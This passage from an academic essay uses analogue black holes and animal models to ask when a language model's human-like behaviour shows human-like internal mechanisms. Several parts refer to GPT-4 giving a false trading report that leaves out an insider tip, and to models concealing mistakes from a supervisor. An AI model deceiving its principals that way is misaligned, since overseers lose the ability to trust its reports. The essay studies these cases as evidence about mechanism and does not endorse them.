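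- **Materiality.** Investigators can recognize the known similarities without first accepting the theory or the inference in question.
- **Causal relevance.** The known similarities help to cause or explain the feature that investigators want to predict.
- **No critical difference.** Investigators know of no difference, and expect none, that would directly undermine the analogy.

Two systems can be material analogues even if they consist of different substances. Dardashti and colleagues deny that sonic black holes are material analogues of black holes, arguing that the two have no physical property in common. Nappo and Cangiotti reply that Hesse allowed for machines built to simulate something else, where the relations between the parts matter rather than the substance. They list several similarities that physicists accept independently of Hawking's model. Both systems have a stable horizon,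 sound and light both travel approximately as waves with a maximum speed, and in both cases physics at very small scales might affect how the waves travel. The shared equations don't count as an independent similarity, because for black holes they depend on the model in doubt.

The first of Nappo and Cangiotti's two arguments for causal relevance is that Hawking's derivation and the derivation for fluids both predict radiation from the behavior of waves near a horizon, without specifying a detailed mechanism of emission. If the fluid radiates even though its equations fail at the scale of atoms, some relation between the horizon and the shortest waves may preserve the effect, and the similarities make it a serious possibility that the same happens in black holes.

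Their second argument uses a result that Unruh published in 2011 about linear amplifiers, devices whose output is proportional to their input. Quantum mechanics requires such a device to add noise, and Unruh showed that the noise has the form of heat. In units that drop the physical constants, its temperature is

T = −ω / (2 ln tanh μ)

where ω is the frequency of the output and μ measures the strength of the amplification. Both quantities come from the amplifier's classical behavior, so the temperature doesn't depend on the device's microscopic details. In Hawking's model, a black hole is a linear amplifier. This last step weakens the argument, however, because anyone who doubts that the model fits black holes can also doubt that black holes amplify in this way.

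The third condition causes the most trouble. In a fluid, short waves travel at different speeds from long ones, which prevents the extreme wavelengths in the calculation from occurring. Nobody knows what prevents them in a black hole. Nappo and Cangiotti argue that the effect persists even when speed depends only moderately on wavelength, and that theorists have found other speculative mechanisms that preserve it. When the dependence is very weak, though, simulations and experiments give more ambiguous results. They also quote Unruh's remark that something could make gravity behave differently, but "it is hard to imagine what that something could be".

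Curiel's informal list of differences between the two systems includes one that physicists already know about. A black hole involves both spacetime and a quantum field, and the radiation is an excitation of the field. In the fluid, the sound is an excitation of the same medium whose flow stands in for spacetime. Whether this difference is critical depends on what produces the radiation, which is one of the questions the experiments are supposed to help settle.

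Requiring only that nobody knows of a critical difference also creates a general problem, because the less investigators know about the target, the more easily they can meet the condition. Failing to find a difference is evidence of similarity only when investigators were able to look for one and searched carefully.

Nappo and Cangiotti claim only limited support for Hawking's prediction. They consider an idealized experiment in which incoming waves stimulate the radiation, and take no position on whether any real experiment comes close enough to it. In their account, physicists begin with more confidence in Hawking's model than in the radiation it predicts, and a successful experiment narrows the gap. This makes sense only if confidence in the model means confidence that it is approximately right, leaving aside the shortest waves, because a model that was right in every respect would guarantee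 the radiation.

### Why mice are better evidence than more fluids

Nappo and Cangiotti see little value in variety for its own sake. If there is no independent reason to connect fluids with black holes, a second or third medium only adds another instance. Generalizing from such instances is especially weak when we know the next case differs from all the previous ones. A new experiment helps if it adds a relevant similarity, for example by producing radiation spontaneously, or if it rules out another explanation of the signal. They also reject the advice to seek out poorly understood media, because experimenters have to understand a medium well to recognize thermal radiation in it.

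This estimate of the value of varied evidence is lower than the Bayesian network's, where evidence from a second kind of fluid noticeably raised the probability of Hawking's model. That happened because the network assumed a substantial link between universality and black holes. Nappo and Cangiotti doubt that anyone has justified such a link, and if it's weak, evidence from further media adds little.

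Inferences from mice to people are better justified. Mice and people inherited much of their biology from common ancestors. This shared descent explains the similarities biologists have already found and gives them reason to expect others they haven't yet checked. If a drug affects an inherited process in mice, it may well affect the same process in people.

Common ancestry doesn't guarantee that a finding in mice will hold in people, since species also change after they separate. But it is a known cause of resemblance between them, and it gives us reason to expect similarities beyond the features studied in any one experiment. The fluid experiments lack such a cause. A physicist chooses a fluid and controls its flow so that its equations will match those of a black hole, which gives no reason to expect the two to match in anything else.

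### The extrapolator's circle

Even with mice, researchers have to decide whether the animals resemble people in the process they care about. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To know that mice are a good guide to a drug's effects on people, researchers seem to need to know already how the drug works in people, which would make the mouse study unnecessary.

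*Models and mechanisms*, an article on extrapolation from animals, describes two requirements for a solution. The solution must explain how an inference can succeed despite causally relevant differences, and how researchers can judge an animal model suitable with only limited information about the target. Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers first work out the mechanism's steps in the animal model, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

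Suppose a drug damages the kidneys of mice. Researchers find that the gut absorbs the drug, the liver converts it into another compound, and that compound kills kidney cells. They already have good reason to think that absorption and the effect on kidney cells are alike in mice and people, but they know that liver enzymes often differ. They can test whether human liver tissue makes the same compound in similar amounts. If it does, they have evidence that the drug would harm people, without having observed the harm or traced the whole process in a human body. If it doesn't, the inference from mice to people fails at the liver step.

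This avoids the circularity because it requires only partial knowledge of the target. Identifying the stages that are safe to skip still takes considerable background knowledge, and common ancestry is one source of it. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that the method will often help economists predict a policy's effects in a new population. He also argues that the methods econometricians have proposed require so much information about the new population that economists could work out the effect from that information alone.

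For black holes, nobody can examine the stage most likely to differ, which is the behavior of the shortest waves at the horizon. Researchers who study language models, by contrast, can often inspect a model's internal activity at the step in dispute. Trott came to Steel's work through problems in language model research, and suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many of these problems are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

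### Analogues that only illustrate

An analogue can be useful even if it confirms nothing about its target. Field (2021) argues in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity* that the fluid experiments have detected a more general kind of Hawking radiation, which can occur in systems other than black holes, and have helped physicists explore the conditions that produce it. On this view, the experiments are successful studies of fluids and horizons whether or not black holes emit Hawking radiation.

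Some analogues have a different purpose. In 2005, Yves Couder, Emmanuel Fort and their team in Paris found that an oil droplet bouncing on a vibrating liquid can move across the surface, guided by the waves it makes. Such droplets can behave in ways that physicists usually associate with quantum particles, such as keeping to certain orbits. They also resemble Louis de Broglie's picture of quantum mechanics from the 1920s, in which a wave guides each particle.

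Evans and Thébault (2020), in *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?*, argue that the droplets illustrate de Broglie's theory but don't confirm it. In what they call an analogue simulation, measurable quantities in the source correspond to measurable quantities in the target, as sonic radiation corresponds to Hawking radiation. Such an experiment can confirm a claim about the target if there is a good argument that the difference in material doesn't matter. In an analogue illustration, something measurable in the source corresponds to something in the target theory that isn't a measurable quantity. The droplets are an illustration because experimenters can observe the wave that guides a droplet, whereas de Broglie's guiding wave belongs to an interpretation of quantum mechanics, and other interpretations don't include it.

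The illustration doesn't confirm the theory because its designers can produce the correspondence whether or not the theory is true. If H is the claim that de Broglie's wave exists and E is a successful illustration of it, then

P(E|H) = P(E)

and the Bayes factor is 1. People can build equally good illustrations of false theories.

Evans and Thébault say that such an experiment provides a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could come about without showing that it does come about that way. This can make an obscure idea easier to grasp or suggest a hypothesis to test by other means. The same experiment can both illustrate an idea and provide evidence, but illustrating the idea well doesn't make it better evidence. In a sonic black hole, for example, the flowing liquid illustrates how curved spacetime could trap light, while the sound it emits may be evidence about Hawking radiation.

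## What could link human and model mechanisms

Anyone who concludes from GPT-4's report that the model follows the same steps as a guilty trader needs an independent reason to think that the same cause operates in both, just as a physicist does when reasoning from a fluid to a black hole. The two main candidates are that hard tasks may leave so few workable solutions that people and models arrive at the same ones, and that models may acquire human processes by learning from human text.

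### From fluids and black holes to people and models

The parts of the two inferences correspond as follows:

| Role | Physics | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | Laboratory fluid | People |
| Target system | Black hole | Language model |
| Known match | Equations | Outputs, including errors |
| Claim about the target | It emits Hawking radiation | It produces its output by human-like steps |
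| Shared assumption | Physics at the smallest scales doesn't affect the radiation | Something leads people and models to the same steps |
| Rival possibility | Spacetime differs from fluids in a way that matters | A different mechanism produces the same output |

The physics column follows the published debate, and the last column extends it to a case that Dardashti and colleagues did not discuss. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have published arguments about both candidates for the shared assumption. Giving either candidate the role that universality plays in the physics, and testing it with Hesse's conditions for a material analogy, goes beyond those arguments.

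The comparison with black holes is imperfect in several ways. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals, but not a black hole's, so conclusions about models depend less on the shared assumption. The assumption helps researchers estimate how probable a human-like mechanism is before they look inside the model, and it matters most when a company gives outsiders no access.

The source here is human cognition, and psychologists understand how people reason or deceive less well than physicists understand fluids. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call for modesty about human thinking partly because its mechanisms are poorly understood. If psychologists disagree about how people solve a problem, the claim that a model solves it "as people do" has no settled meaning. The model might match one theory of human reasoning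 and contradict another.

The two inferences also have different aims. Experimenters detect radiation from a fluid to predict radiation that nobody has seen in the target system. An observer of GPT-4 has already seen the behavior in both humans and the model, and wants to know what causes it in the model. Physicists also adjust the source until its equations match the target's, whereas developers adjust the target, changing the same output that the observer later cites as evidence.

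Anyone who claims that two systems share a mechanism also has to specify how closely they must match. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes two standards from the philosophy of neuroscience. Craver and Kaplan proposed that a model explains a system only if the model's parts map onto the parts of the system's mechanism. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins relaxed this requirement to allow a match at a more abstract level, without identical internal structures. In the trading case, GPT-4 could meet the relaxed standard if it represented what the manager believes and used that representation to choose a false report, regardless of how it encoded the belief.

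### Hard tasks and few solutions

Many more programs can distinguish a black picture from a white one than can recognize thousands of kinds of objects in photographs. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, named the general idea the contravariance principle. For networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other in important respects.

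The principle could explain some findings about vision. Among networks trained to recognize images, the more accurate ones also tend to better predict how neurons in the visual system respond. Early layers best match early visual areas, and later layers match later ones. Nobody trained the networks to match brains, but if the task has few solutions, evolution and training may have found similar ones.

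Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned a version of the principle into theorems. They distinguish two ways in which a layer of one network can match a layer of another. In weak alignment, a linear formula converts the activity of the whole layer in network A into that of network B:

z_B = T z_A + a

where z_A and z_B are the lists of numbers in the two layers, T is a fixed table of weights and a is a fixed list of offsets. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

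Their first theorem says that weak alignment at two neighboring layers forces some strong alignment at the earlier one:

share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in A's layer, and m is the smallest number of units whose nonlinear behavior the task requires at that layer. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600 of them, at least 60 percent must have a counterpart. The proof relies on a typical unit staying at zero until its input passes a threshold, then rising. A linear formula can stretch or mix the activity, but it can't remove the bend at the threshold. If the two networks match both before and after the bend, their bends must line up.

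Yamins and Nayebi call their second main result zippering. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and neither contains redundant units, the alignment extends backward through the earlier layers. Exceptions exist, but a network with randomly drawn weights would have zero probability of being one. Trained weights are not drawn at random, but they see no reason to expect training to favor the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave that question open, along with whether real networks and brains are free enough of redundancy for the result to apply.

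Experiments give some support. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In that work, harder tasks made separately trained networks behave more alike internally, even as their weights became more different. They describe the evidence for language models as messier. Across several dozen models, layers at the same relative depth tend to arrange their activity similarly, but architecture, training objective and later fine-tuning all make a substantial difference.

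The theorems apply to two solutions to the same task, so they are hard to apply to people and language models. Language models are pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of words. People learn to speak from far less language, while also learning to move, see and get along with others. People also can't keep every earlier word of a long document in mind, whereas a language model's attention heads can retrieve information from any position in the text it is processing. Learners under different constraints may have different workable solutions, even if each has only a few.

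The task also has to be hard in the relevant respect. Omitting an insider tip from one report is easy, even for Shkolnikov's coin-flipping program, but it is much harder to report what a guilty trader would in every situation, including ones no one has described. Contravariance therefore gives some reason to infer a shared mechanism from consistent success across demanding variations, but very little reason to infer one from a single transcript. Yamins and Nayebi similarly advise neuroscientists to use complex, natural tasks rather than simplified ones that many different mechanisms could solve.

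### Convergence between systems with different tasks

A related hypothesis doesn't require the task to be the same. In *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that larger vision models and larger language models match more closely in which items they represent as similar, even though one kind is trained on pictures and the other on text. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both reflect facts about dogs, and a network that models either one well may have to model those facts.

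*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people by treating brain activity as another product of the same reality. If the hypothesis holds and brains share the representation, larger and more capable models should match brain activity better. People and language models would then have something in common besides human text. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement in such cases, which their theorems don't cover, than between two solutions to one task.

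Critics have questioned how much converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values in each representation. For two unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ standardized values, measured on n items, the expected total squared covariance is

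d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

so wider networks can appear more similar by chance. Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 chances to find one.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which picture went with which caption, measuring how similar the networks looked each time, and checking whether the real pairing scored higher. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. One common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. A measure of whether each item has the same nearest neighbors in both networks still had a correlation of about 0.85 after the correction. They concluded that networks converge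 on which items are close to which, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement or on exact distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove signs of overall convergence, so the stronger claim remains open. They also point out that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of strict agreement, while the evidence for it is overlap between neighbors, a much looser form. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence in some large-scale relations between items as well as in local ones, but it weakens as the measure requires closer agreement about distances.

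Two systems could represent exactly the same items as neighbors and still use different mechanisms. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports something like this among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Their representations were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the models reached an answer, and the similarity didn't extend to how they reasoned. It was greatest on hard problems that the models failed to solve. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't account for the similarity, though this doesn't contradict contravariance, which concerns networks that succeed at a hard task.

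The same study found that untrained models were more alike (similarity score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and it attributes part of the resemblance to shared architecture. People don't share that architecture, so convergence among models overstates how much convergence we should expect between models and people.

Another objection, from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is that correlated activity can't show what a network represents. If a state is active for both dogs and the grassy backgrounds common in photographs of dogs, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether it represents dogs, grass, or "dog or grass". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Two systems might therefore be active on the same items but respond to different features of them.

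### Whether convergence meets Hesse's conditions

Convergence meets Hesse's materiality condition fairly well in vision, because researchers can measure how neurons and networks respond to the same images without first assuming a shared mechanism. In language, people and models produce similar text, but saying they solve the same problem assumes part of what needs support.

Convergence is also somewhat causally relevant, because the demands of a task limit which mechanisms can solve it. The argument is more plausible for keeping track of who did what in a long story than for feeling tempted to hide a mistake. Almost any good predictor has to keep track of who did what somehow, whereas many different mechanisms could produce convincing writing about temptation.

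The requirement that investigators know of no critical difference poses the most serious problem. People and language models differ in their tasks, memory, training data and architecture, and each of these affects which solutions are workable. Physicists worried about an unknown difference between fluids and spacetime, but several relevant differences between people and language models are already known. Only evidence about the particular behavior could show that they don't matter.

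### What human text can pass on

Training on human text connects people and models more directly, because the text's writers had aims and beliefs. Hussain and colleagues argue that a model could predict the text better by learning to model those aims and using them in its predictions. Its internal objectives might then come to resemble human ones.

A system trained only to predict the next token can still be complicated. Evolution selects organisms by a simple criterion, leaving descendants, yet it produced people who do mathematics and plan for retirement. This comparison answers one bad argument for denying that models think, but it is not evidence that they think as people do.

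Experiments with board games show that a network trained to predict a record can learn to represent some of what produced it. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board, and found that a probe could recover the state of the board from the network's activity. Karvonen did the same for chess and also found a representation of the players' skill, which the lists of moves don't include.

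But representing a player's skill is different from choosing moves as that player does. A chess commentator can recognize a beginner and predict a blunder without sharing the beginner's confusion. Likewise, a language model might represent what a writer wants because this helps it predict the next sentence, but produce that sentence in a different way than the writer would.

Human text easily satisfies Hesse's materiality condition, because we don't need a theory of cognition to know that people wrote the training data. The link is also causal, but it is weaker than the shared descent that supports inferences from mice to humans, because a language model receives only the output of human cognitive mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves.

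How much human writing reveals about the thinking behind it probably varies by subject. People often write out the steps of a calculation or the reasons for a decision, so a model has many examples of both. They rarely describe how they recognize a voice or find the next word, and most couldn't if they tried. People also sometimes reach a conclusion first and think of the reasons later, so a model trained on their explanations might learn how people justify decisions rather than how they make them.

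The condition about critical differences is again the hardest to meet. If two mechanisms predict the text equally well, pretraining doesn't favor the more human-like one. So although pretraining on human text connects the model to people, it can also explain the resemblance without a shared mechanism.

### How the same training weakens the evidence

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a model shares a certain mechanism with people. The model then shows human-like behavior in a test, which has a probability of 0.9 if the model shares the mechanism.

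For a system with no exposure to human behavior, a close match might be a surprising coincidence. If its probability under a different mechanism is 0.1, the posterior probability of a shared mechanism is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

For a system that developers trained to reproduce human text, a match is much less surprising. If its probability under a different mechanism is 0.8, the result is

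(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The behavior and the prior are the same in both cases. Only the alternative explanation has changed, and almost all of the support disappears:

| Probability of the behavior under a different mechanism | Bayes factor | Posterior probability of a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.22 |
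| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |

These figures are illustrative, and the right ones will vary by behavior. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that training on human text makes a shared mechanism more likely. If the observer accepted Hussain and colleagues' argument and doubled the prior to 0.4, the posterior with a Bayes factor of 1.125 would be about 0.43. To reach 0.69, the observer would need a prior of about 0.67, so nearly all the confidence would come from the argument about training rather than from the behavior.

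If training on human text justifies a high prior that a model has human-like mechanisms, it also makes the model's human-like output weaker evidence for them than the same output would be from a system that had never encountered people. Sceptics are mistaken if they use the training to explain away the output without considering that it may also have instilled human-like processes.

More tests of the same kind may not help much. If each result has a Bayes factor of 1.125, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.69 would take 19 independent results. But the results are unlikely to be independent, because a model that can imitate people's answers to one familiar psychological test can probably imitate their answers to the next, whatever mechanism it uses. Physicists who suspect that only spacetime is unusual face the same problem, since they would expect every fluid to radiate anyway.

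### The mimicry argument

*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) explains when a resemblance stops being good evidence of what normally accompanies it. Its standard example is the viceroy butterfly, which evolved wings resembling those of the toxic monarch because predators avoid the monarch's pattern as a sign of poison.

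In their definition, the model, in the biologist's sense of the thing being copied, has an observable trait S1 that normally indicates a further feature F. A receiver treats S1 as a sign of F. Something with a similar trait S2 counts as a mimic if S2 is best explained by its resemblance to S1 and the receiver's response to that resemblance, rather than by the mimic having F. For the butterflies, S1 and S2 are the wing patterns, F is toxicity and the receivers are predators.

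A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on also fits the definition of a mimic. A person who says "hello" usually intends to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers knew how children would hear it. Schwitzgebel and Pober classify language models as mimics because pretraining selects them for matching human text that readers will find meaningful. If people had written different things about the same world, the models would give different answers.

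Their argument about consciousness then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system is a mimic, the trait S2 is not normally enough to infer that it has F.
2. Many AI systems mimic traits that indicate consciousness in people.
3. So observers can't infer that these systems are conscious from those traits alone.

The conclusion is only that the usual evidence is insufficient. The systems could still be conscious, because a mimic can have F. For example, a butterfly might acquire a toxic chemical because it was the easiest way to produce the right color. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that language models might sometimes imitate people successfully by developing internal states like human ones. Establishing this would require either direct evidence of F or an argument that nothing could produce S2 without it.

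Contravariance is an argument of the latter kind. If a task is so demanding that only systems with F can perform it, a successful mimic must have F. Schwitzgebel and Pober give the example of memory, since the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. But a mimic only has to be good enough for its audience, and readers are often easy to satisfy, in which case many different mechanisms could succeed.

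The argument has a different consequence when F is a mechanism instead of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober doubt that any further argument could currently settle whether an AI system is conscious, because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. But researchers who specify a mechanism can look for its parts inside the model and test what they do, so the argument gives them a reason to investigate rather than suspend judgment.

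They also begin with a presumption that wouldn't carry over to mechanisms. They think we should assume by default that aliens with sophisticated behavior are conscious, because it would be an odd piece of luck if humans were nearly alone in being conscious. We have no similar reason to think that aliens who build spacecraft do arithmetic by the same steps as humans. Mimicry cancels the presumption of consciousness, but there was no strong presumption of a particular mechanism for it to cancel, except in systems such as other people that share our biology.

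When developers later train a model by rewarding correct answers or completed tasks, they select for something besides resemblance to human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this makes models less purely mimics, and say their argument would no longer apply to a system trained mainly through direct engagement with the world. Rewarding a correct proof makes imitation a worse explanation of the proof, but it doesn't select for the steps a human would take, so it remains open whether the model found the proof as a mathematician would.

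### When "mere imitation" becomes a dismissal

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro objects that people have often used the charge of imitation to avoid recognizing intelligence in groups they distrust. In 1772, Boston printers refused to publish the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, because they didn't believe she could have written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement confirming that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had already decided what an African writer could be.

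Gilestro finds the same pattern in the study of animals. Bumblebees can learn to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee. In one experiment, the observers later used the closest ball instead of the farther one they had seen moved, so they weren't just copying the other bee's actions. Gilestro says sceptics still kept describing insect behavior as reflex. He compares only the form of the reasoning with Wheatley's case, and calls the wrongs of slavery incommensurable with anything at issue in debates about AI.

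In the trap Gilestro defines, someone assumes that a kind of being lacks an ability, sees it behave in a way that would normally be evidence of the ability, and reinterprets the behavior to preserve the assumption. To avoid this, sceptics should state before seeing the results what measurable evidence would change their minds, and they should apply the same standard to people and animals.

This is a good test, and the imitation explanation can pass it. A researcher making a claim about mechanism can specify which internal steps would show that a model does more than reproduce the surface of human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober also base their doubt on how developers train language models, and they describe the kind of training that would remove it. The Boston printers had no comparable evidence about how Wheatley wrote; she had learned from books, as had every other poet they published.

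Gilestro's main conclusion is about intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments. A system could have that ability and use steps that no person uses. So someone can accept Gilestro's case for intelligence in language models and still doubt that their mechanisms are human-like. Calling something "mere imitation" confuses these two questions, because "mere" suggests that a system must work as people do to be intelligent.

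Gilestro imagines a language model that arrives on an alien probe with no record of how it was made. Gilestro suspects that many people would call it intelligent more readily than they would an identical model from a company on Earth. Gilestro grants that a system's history is evidence, but asks how much weight it should keep as other evidence accumulates.

For claims about mechanism, the difference in treatment can be reasonable. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the probe's system learned from human text. With the earlier figures, the probability of human-like behavior under a different mechanism is halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, or 0.45. The posterior is then 0.33, compared with 0.22 for a system known to have learned from human text. The observer applies the same standard to both systems but has different information about them. If researchers could inspect both and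 found the same internal steps, the gap between the two posteriors should shrink.

### What imitation predicts poorly

Whether the evidence counts against imitation depends on what "imitation" means. In the crudest version, a model stores passages and repeats them, or relies only on which words tend to occur together. Gilestro gives several reasons to reject this. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text may take up 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can memorize some passages but not all of them. Word associations alone also make it hard to explain the representations of game boards, or why a small network studied by Nanda and colleagues uses trigonometry to do modular arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock).

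These findings are compatible with the broader form of the imitation explanation, which does not specify a mechanism. For example, representing a chessboard helps a model predict chess moves. The trigonometric method shows that a network can learn a real algorithm, but few people would do clock arithmetic that way, so evidence against crude copying does not necessarily show that a model uses human-like steps.

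Gilestro describes an AI system that worked through 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found apparently new solutions to five, and mathematicians verified them. A program that only repeated known proofs would not have done this, but the success doesn't show whether the system searched for the proofs in a human way.

The broader explanation is harder to test because its defenders can choose which people they say the model is imitating. Gilestro cites a study by Loru and colleagues in which six models judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 percent of the time, while human non-experts performed at chance. This result fits imitation of experts much better than imitation of ordinary readers, but the training text contains writing by both. To make a testable prediction, defenders have to say in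 advance whose writing the model will follow in a given situation.

The most informative cases would be human-like patterns that a model has little opportunity to learn from its training text. Suppose psychologists invented a new kind of puzzle and found that people consistently make an odd mistake on it that nobody had written about. If a model that had never seen the results made the same mistake, imitation would be a weaker explanation. It would still be possible, because the mistake might follow from habits visible elsewhere in human writing, so the probability that a model with a different mechanism would make the mistake might be 0.3 instead of 0.8. With the earlier prior of 0.2, the posterior would be about 0.43.

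Developers could test more directly whether a behavior, such as concealing a mistake from a supervisor, is copied from examples in the training text. They would remove every example of it they can find and train a new model on what remains. If the new model still concealed its mistakes in the situations where people would, copied examples would be a less likely cause. The test would be expensive for a large model and incomplete for any model, because the remaining text would include other stories that teach concealment, such as those about spouses and spies.

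## Different mechanisms behind the same behavior

Even if researchers could rule out copied examples as the cause of a model's concealment, several mechanisms might still fit all their observations, a problem called underdetermination.

Sometimes more behavioral tests would show that two systems work differently. Shkolnikov's coin-flipping program matches GPT-4 in a single transcript, but a few dozen trials would distinguish them. In other cases, no behavioral test could distinguish two systems, because they would respond identically to every possible input despite having different mechanisms.

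### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that could take place in an hour and kept those in which one speaker always replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. An interrogator could not tell the machine from a person in an hour, even though it only searches a list.

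Language models can't work this way, because the table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Even if almost all of these strings are nonsense, the rest would be far too many to store in a model's billions of weights.

The size argument doesn't rule out a large collection of shortcuts, because one shortcut can cover an enormous number of strings. For example, a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, gives the last digit of any sum of two whole numbers. A model could hold many such rules without having a general method for the task.

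Block's machine is imaginary, but He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with a similar property in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. In one network, each of four noisy on-off units takes input from the other three, while in the other the signal passes along a chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the probability of any given result is the same for both networks, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network identifies which one it is with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

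The match holds only for that delay, much as Block's table works for only an hour. Whether behavior could ever distinguish two systems therefore depends on which tests an investigator is allowed to run.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have also looked for examples among networks that learn a task by themselves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle. The researchers argued that some networks then used a "Clock" algorithm, which treats each number as an angle and adds the two angles.

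They argued that other networks used a "Pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so a network can find a pair's sum from the line its midpoint is on.

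This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The weakness is visible in the scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the Pizza score has an extra factor that falls toward zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

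Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent.

If both networks add correctly, a tester who sees only their answers can't tell the algorithms apart, but one who also sees the scores can. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the supposed Pizza network and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

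Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the trained networks differ in this way. They compared hundreds of networks, analyzing together all the units that use the same circle. In both the supposed Clock networks and the Pizza networks, the activity of each such group formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

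A network with a different design, which received the two numbers side by side without first combining them, kept their positions separate, and its activity formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. The Clock and the Pizza are still two ways to do the same task, but it's no longer safe to cite the original networks as examples of the two.

Language models provide other examples. He and colleagues tested three models from one family that could name a country's capital with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. They could make a model prefer another country's capital by patching in attention heads from a prompt about that country. Succeeding more than 90 percent of the time required two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but three in both a smaller and a larger model.

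*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models with about a billion parameters reach the same capability through different mechanisms. It compares them to vertebrates, octopuses and insects, which all see, but with different proteins.

### Several mechanisms in one model

A model may also use more than one mechanism to produce the same behavior. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a language model typically has a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. For instance, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92, while others work out its final digits. The model combines these results to get 95.

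Mechanisms that produce the same behavior can differ greatly in quality. A network trained on lists of Othello moves tracks the board, but it also has narrow rules for particular moves and tends to favor edge squares late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that in the last few moves it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few empty squares remain.

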